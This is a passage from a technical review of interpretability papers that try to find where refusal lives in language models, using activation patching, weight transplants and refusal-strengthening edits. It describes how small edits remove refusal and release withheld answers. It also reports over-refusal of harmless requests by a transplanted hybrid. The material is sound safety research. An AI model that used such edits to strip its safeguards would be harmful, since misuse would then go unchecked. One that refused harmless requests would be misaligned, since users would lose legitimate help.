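Removing any part brings the score to zero, but halving any one part is enough to end refusal. Suppose three teams each search a different part for the smallest edit that ends refusal. The first lowers $a$ by 0.5, the second lowers $b$ by 1, and the third lowers $c$ by 2.5. Each team can truthfully report that a small edit to one part ended refusal without affecting harmless requests, and each might call its part the refusal mechanism.

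Now start from a model in which all three strengths are zero. Installing the detector, the link or the writer alone leaves the score at zero, and so does installing any two of them. A removal experiment succeeds at every part of the chain, but a restoration experiment with one part fails unless the other two are already in place. (If either of two parts could produce refusal alone, building would be the easier task.)

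Restoration experiments can also succeed for the wrong reason. An edit that adds 10 to the refusal score for every request makes the model refuse all harmful requests, even without a detector, but it also makes the model refuse to explain how to bake bread. A restoration test therefore has to include harmless requests.

### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, compared removing and restoring refusal in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. They gave it questions with two possible answers, A and B. One version of the prompt told the model to answer with the letter, and the other told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and write "REFUSE". The researchers then copied the residual stream at chosen layers and token positions from one run into the other. Copying from the answering run tests whether the model gives the withheld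 answer, and copying from the refusing run tests whether it refuses again. The experiment changed activations rather than weights, and the refusals followed an instruction in the prompt, so the results may not carry over to refusals that come from safety training.

The table shows the percentage of replies that gave the right letter and the percentage that contained a refusal phrase. A reply can count toward both. All figures are for layer 16 except the first release result, which comes from layers 22 and 26.

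| Positions copied | Release: right letter | Release: refusal phrase | Restoration: right letter | Restoration: refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Last two | 50 | 0 | 17 | 66 |
| Last three | 100 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Last four | not reported | not reported | 100 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that releasing an answer is more local than restoring refusal. Changing one position brought out the right letter every time, but it never restored a refusal at any of the three layers they tested. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models showed a similar difference.

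The difference between releasing an answer and restoring refusal is less clear-cut than it sounds. Half of the replies released by changing one position still contained a refusal phrase. In these results, getting the right letter every time with no refusal took three positions, as did the best restoration. Copying a fourth position undid the restoration completely, which is hard to explain if refusal merely occupies more positions than an answer does. Liu and colleagues treat this as interference between positions.

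Their main summary figure is also weaker evidence than the replies. It measures how often the right letter has a higher logit than the wrong one, which was 1.00 after release and 0.50 after the attempted restoration. But the unpatched refusing run also scores 0.50, so a patch that perfectly restored the refusing state would score the same.

The output format may also explain part of the difference. The answer is a single letter, while a refusal may take several tokens, and the model writes the later ones with an instruction to answer still in its prompt. As a control, the researchers told the model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, and changing one position then switched its behaviour in both directions. However, the wrong letter is as short as the right one. Target words such as "PASS" and "SKIP" would match a refusal more closely, but the paper reports only the release direction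 for them. When the answers were whole sentences, the difference was reversed, with patching reproducing the exact wording of the wrong answer every time but that of the right answer in only 17% of cases.

A smaller test used 66 realistic harmful requests for speeches, discussion threads and blog posts. Patching released harmful content at similar rates at layer 16 (64% of cases) and layer 22 (62%), but it restored refusal in 45% of cases at layer 16 and only 2% at layer 22.

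Liu and colleagues also averaged the difference between the refusing and answering activations and added it to answering runs. Adding half the average difference at layer 16 cut correct answers from 100% to zero, but explicit refusals reached 84% only when they added twice the average difference. A small addition can therefore stop the model from answering correctly without making it refuse reliably, so counting only lost answers would overestimate how well the added difference produces refusals.

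In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the average direction also accounted for most of the difference between the two runs, but adding or removing it had no effect on the replies. The result for the larger model may be due to the choice of layers, because copying its entire residual stream at layers 16, 22 and 26 also had no effect. The withheld answer became measurable only when the researchers patched layers 40 to 58.

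### Moving weights from a safe model into an unsafe one

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, ran the restoration test on weights. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, one with extra safety training and one without, and copied selected weight matrices from the safe model into the unsafe one. The hybrid's weights are

$$W_{\text{hybrid}} = W_{\text{unsafe}} + m \odot (W_{\text{safe}} - W_{\text{unsafe}})$$

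where $m$ is 1 for the copied weights and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the second was a safety-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and its original.

The researchers used three benchmarks of harmful requests and a fourth, OR-Bench, of harmless requests that models often refuse. From each harmful set they kept 30 requests that the safe model had refused and the unsafe one had answered. The table shows how many of the 30 each hybrid refused.

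| Weights copied | Pair | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | RealSafe | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| All MLPs | RealSafe | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| All attention | Llama | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLPs | Llama | 21 | 4 | 17 |

In a larger test of the RealSafe pair, the MLP hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful requests and the attention hybrid refused 8. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid, so the transplant carried over some of the safe model's excessive caution.

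These two hybrids also reveal what removal would have found. A model with safe attention and unsafe MLPs is, apart from minor components, the safe model with its MLP changes undone. If the safe model would again refuse all 100 requests, the two tests compare as follows:

| Part | Refusals gained by adding it to the unsafe model | Refusals lost by taking it out of the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 61 | 92 |
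| Attention | 8 | 39 |

Both parts look more important when removed than when restored. The difference is 31 refusals in each row, because the two parts together produce 31 more refusals than the sum of what each adds alone. The three-part chain is the extreme case, since removing any one part eliminates every refusal but installing one alone restores none.

Zong and colleagues conclude that MLP weights carry most of the refusal behaviour. But the MLPs in the RealSafe pair contain about seven times as many weights as the attention layers. A block of four MLP layers has about as many weights as all the attention layers, and single blocks restored between 4 and 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 8 for attention. The MLPs' advantage may therefore come largely from their size.

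The paper also reports that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11, because a step-by-step search for the best blocks chose that block first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. Two of those choices, both on SGXSTest, were ties in the number of refusals restored. Five RealSafe blocks restored three each and no Llama block restored any, so the number of other safe answers decided the order. On the larger set, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and the next-best block restored 11. Other blocks of the same size did nearly as well in some tests.

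Differences this small can easily arise by chance, because the models' replies were randomly sampled. On OR-Bench, the hybrid with all the RealSafe MLPs refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless requests. The finished model is the same whatever order the researchers added the blocks in, so the order can't explain this range, although the paper says it does.

The blocks' effects are not additive. In the Llama pair, transplanting the eight blocks one at a time restored a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt, while transplanting them together restored 21. Either a chain of necessary parts or many small contributions to a score that has to cross a threshold would produce this pattern.

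The evidence that transplanting six of the seven RealSafe blocks works better than transplanting all seven is weak. Six blocks restored 24 refusals on TwinPrompt, while all seven restored 19. In the larger test, six restored 64 and all seven restored 61. The last block may interfere with the others, but the search method could also explain the difference. At each step, the search kept the combination that scored best on the same requests, which favours lucky results, except at the last step, where using all seven blocks was the only option.

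### Edits that strengthen refusal

A transplant copies weights that safety training produced. Other methods can make any change that increases refusal, so their success is weaker evidence about location. Suppose damage has reduced the link in the three-part chain from 2 to 0.5, so that harmful requests score only 2.5. Copying back the original detector or writer changes nothing, because neither was damaged. But a freely chosen edit can restore the score of 10 without repairing the link, by raising the detector from 1 to 4 or the writer from 5 to 20.

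Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthened refusal with a rank-one edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If $\hat{s}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the matrix's rows, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

For an input $o$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar{w}\cdot o)\,\hat{s}$ to the output. The quantity $\bar{w}\cdot o$ is the average of the numbers in the original output $Wo$, which has no obvious connection with harm. The edit probably restores refusal by raising a score that already differs between harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't need to detect harm itself. If a harmful request scores 4, a harmless one scores 0 and the threshold for refusal is 5, adding 2 to both scores makes the model refuse only the harmful request.

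The edit raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in all nine chat models the researchers tested. In Yi-6B-Chat, it rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with harmless requests fell only from 99.6% to 97.7%. The researchers also edited four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. To find a useful direction in these models, they added a system prompt that told the model to reject harmful requests, then removed the prompt after the edit. In a 3-billion-parameter Dolphin model, this method raised the rate of safe replies from 50.0% to 86.0%. A direction found without the prompt lowered the rate to 33.6%.

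Abu Shairah and colleagues take the success with Dolphin models as evidence that a latent safety direction had survived in them. This is plausible for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, where a direction found without the system prompt also raised the rate of safe replies, from 65.8% to 88.9%. In the other three models, directions found without the prompt lowered the rate. The system prompt may have created the signal in those models, since a model that follows instructions can refuse when told to.

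The test of location compared edits to layers centred on the one where the direction was found with edits to randomly chosen layers. Refusal rose similarly as more random layers were edited, although the results varied widely between draws. The choice of layers mattered, but being near the located layer gave no clear advantage.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to make models refuse chosen categories of request, such as those for legal advice. They used a gradient method to rank the output channels of the MLPs by their influence on refusal and selected the top 15% to 20%, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights. They then trained two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the selected weights. The edit adds a multiple of the difference between the copies to the original model:

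$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

They compared this with editing the lowest-ranked channels and with editing the same MLP output matrices without selecting channels. The table gives refusal rates in percent, averaged over five categories.

| Weights edited | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Gemma-3-4B, harmful | Gemma-3-4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
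| None | 25.8 | 1.2 | 22.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest-ranked channels | 44.7 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 8.2 |
| Highest-ranked channels | 65.0 | 5.6 | 69.0 | 5.6 |
| Whole output matrices | 65.0 | 8.3 | 65.9 | 5.2 |

Kasliwal and colleagues argue that the edit works because it targets the right sites. The Llama results partly support this, but in Gemma the lowest-ranked channels, which should matter least, produced 92% of the improvement. The comparison also favours the highest-ranked channels, because the researchers tuned the strength $\alpha$ for those and used the same value for the lowest-ranked ones. In Llama, the edit to the lowest-ranked channels hardly affected harmless requests, so a stronger version might have closed part of the gap. As with the experiments on truthfulness, a fair comparison requires tuning the edit separately for each site.

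The selected channels in Llama-3.1-8B were mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with few in the middle. Zong and colleagues found their best block in layers 8 to 11 of a closely related model. These results need not conflict, because the two methods measure different things. The gradient ranking measures how strongly a channel affects the output, while the transplant measures how much a trained change helps a model that lacks it.

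Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, tested whether a small set of weights could produce refusals on its own and whether it was a good target for safety training. They took three models that had not yet had safety training and learned which rows of the MLP matrices to keep. When they kept less than 1% of the rows, switched off the rest and left attention intact, each model refused every harmful request in the test. The complete models had refused between 16% and 48% of them.

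The search rewarded refusing harmful requests but not answering harmless ones, so a network that refused everything would also score 100%, as would the three-part chain after the edit that adds 10 to every score. The paper reports no results on harmless requests for the isolated rows, so their 100% score doesn't prove that they are sufficient for refusal.

The second experiment is more convincing. Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the selected rows and compared this with training an equal number of random rows. In both cases, training could find the best edit to those rows. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench attacks that succeeded after training on refusal examples, averaged over four runs.

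| Model | Before training | Random rows trained | Selected rows trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3 | 20.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 12.6 | 5.4 |

Training the selected rows worked better than training random rows in all three models, and the differences were statistically significant. But training random rows still achieved 63% to 79% of the reduction. The results varied more with preference training. In Mistral, training random rows barely helped, and attacks still succeeded 37.7% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the selected rows. In Qwen, training either set reduced successful attacks to zero, and the model with trained random rows refused fewer harmless requests (8.0% compared with 17.6%).

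Repeated searches of the same model selected different sets of rows. These sets overlapped by only 26% on average, yet each could produce refusals when isolated. Safety training thus seems to work better in some parts of the model than in others, but it can establish refusal in many of those parts.

### What a restored refusal adds

Removing weights can stop a model from refusing just by disrupting the model in general. Restoring refusal is harder to explain that way, because general damage is unlikely to make a model start refusing harmful requests while it still answers harmless ones. If the weights used to restore refusal come from a safety-trained version of the model, the result also shows that training changed something in those weights that affects refusal, which removing weights from a single model cannot show.

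The part that restoration identifies still depends on what the receiving model lacks. If a model has the detector and the writer but no link, installing the link raises the score from 0 to 10. In a model that lacks only the writer, the whole increase would come from installing the writer. In base models that already largely separate harmful from harmless prompts, like those that Kazemi and colleagues studied, restoration may mainly identify later parts of the chain.

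The MLP transplant in the RealSafe pair restored refusals, but it doesn't show how the new MLPs contributed. MLPs cannot move information between tokens, so in the 61 cases where the hybrid refused, the unsafe model's own attention layers must have carried whatever the refusal needed from the request to the reply. The new MLPs could have improved the detection of harm, strengthened the signal on its way to the reply, or made refusal words more likely in response to a signal that was already there.

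The frozen-probe test that Cao and colleagues used on fine-tuned models could help to distinguish these possibilities, with probes trained on the unsafe model and applied to the hybrid:

| What the transplanted MLPs improve | Harm signal at the end of the request | Harm signal just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of harm | Stronger | Stronger |
| Strength of the signal on its way to the reply | Unchanged | Stronger |
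| Writing of refusal words | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A transplant might do more than one of these things. A frozen probe could also miss a signal that the new weights represent differently. Zong and colleagues say their experiments locate where safety information is stored "rather than how it is computed", and they plan to study the computation with activation patching, causal tracing and probes.
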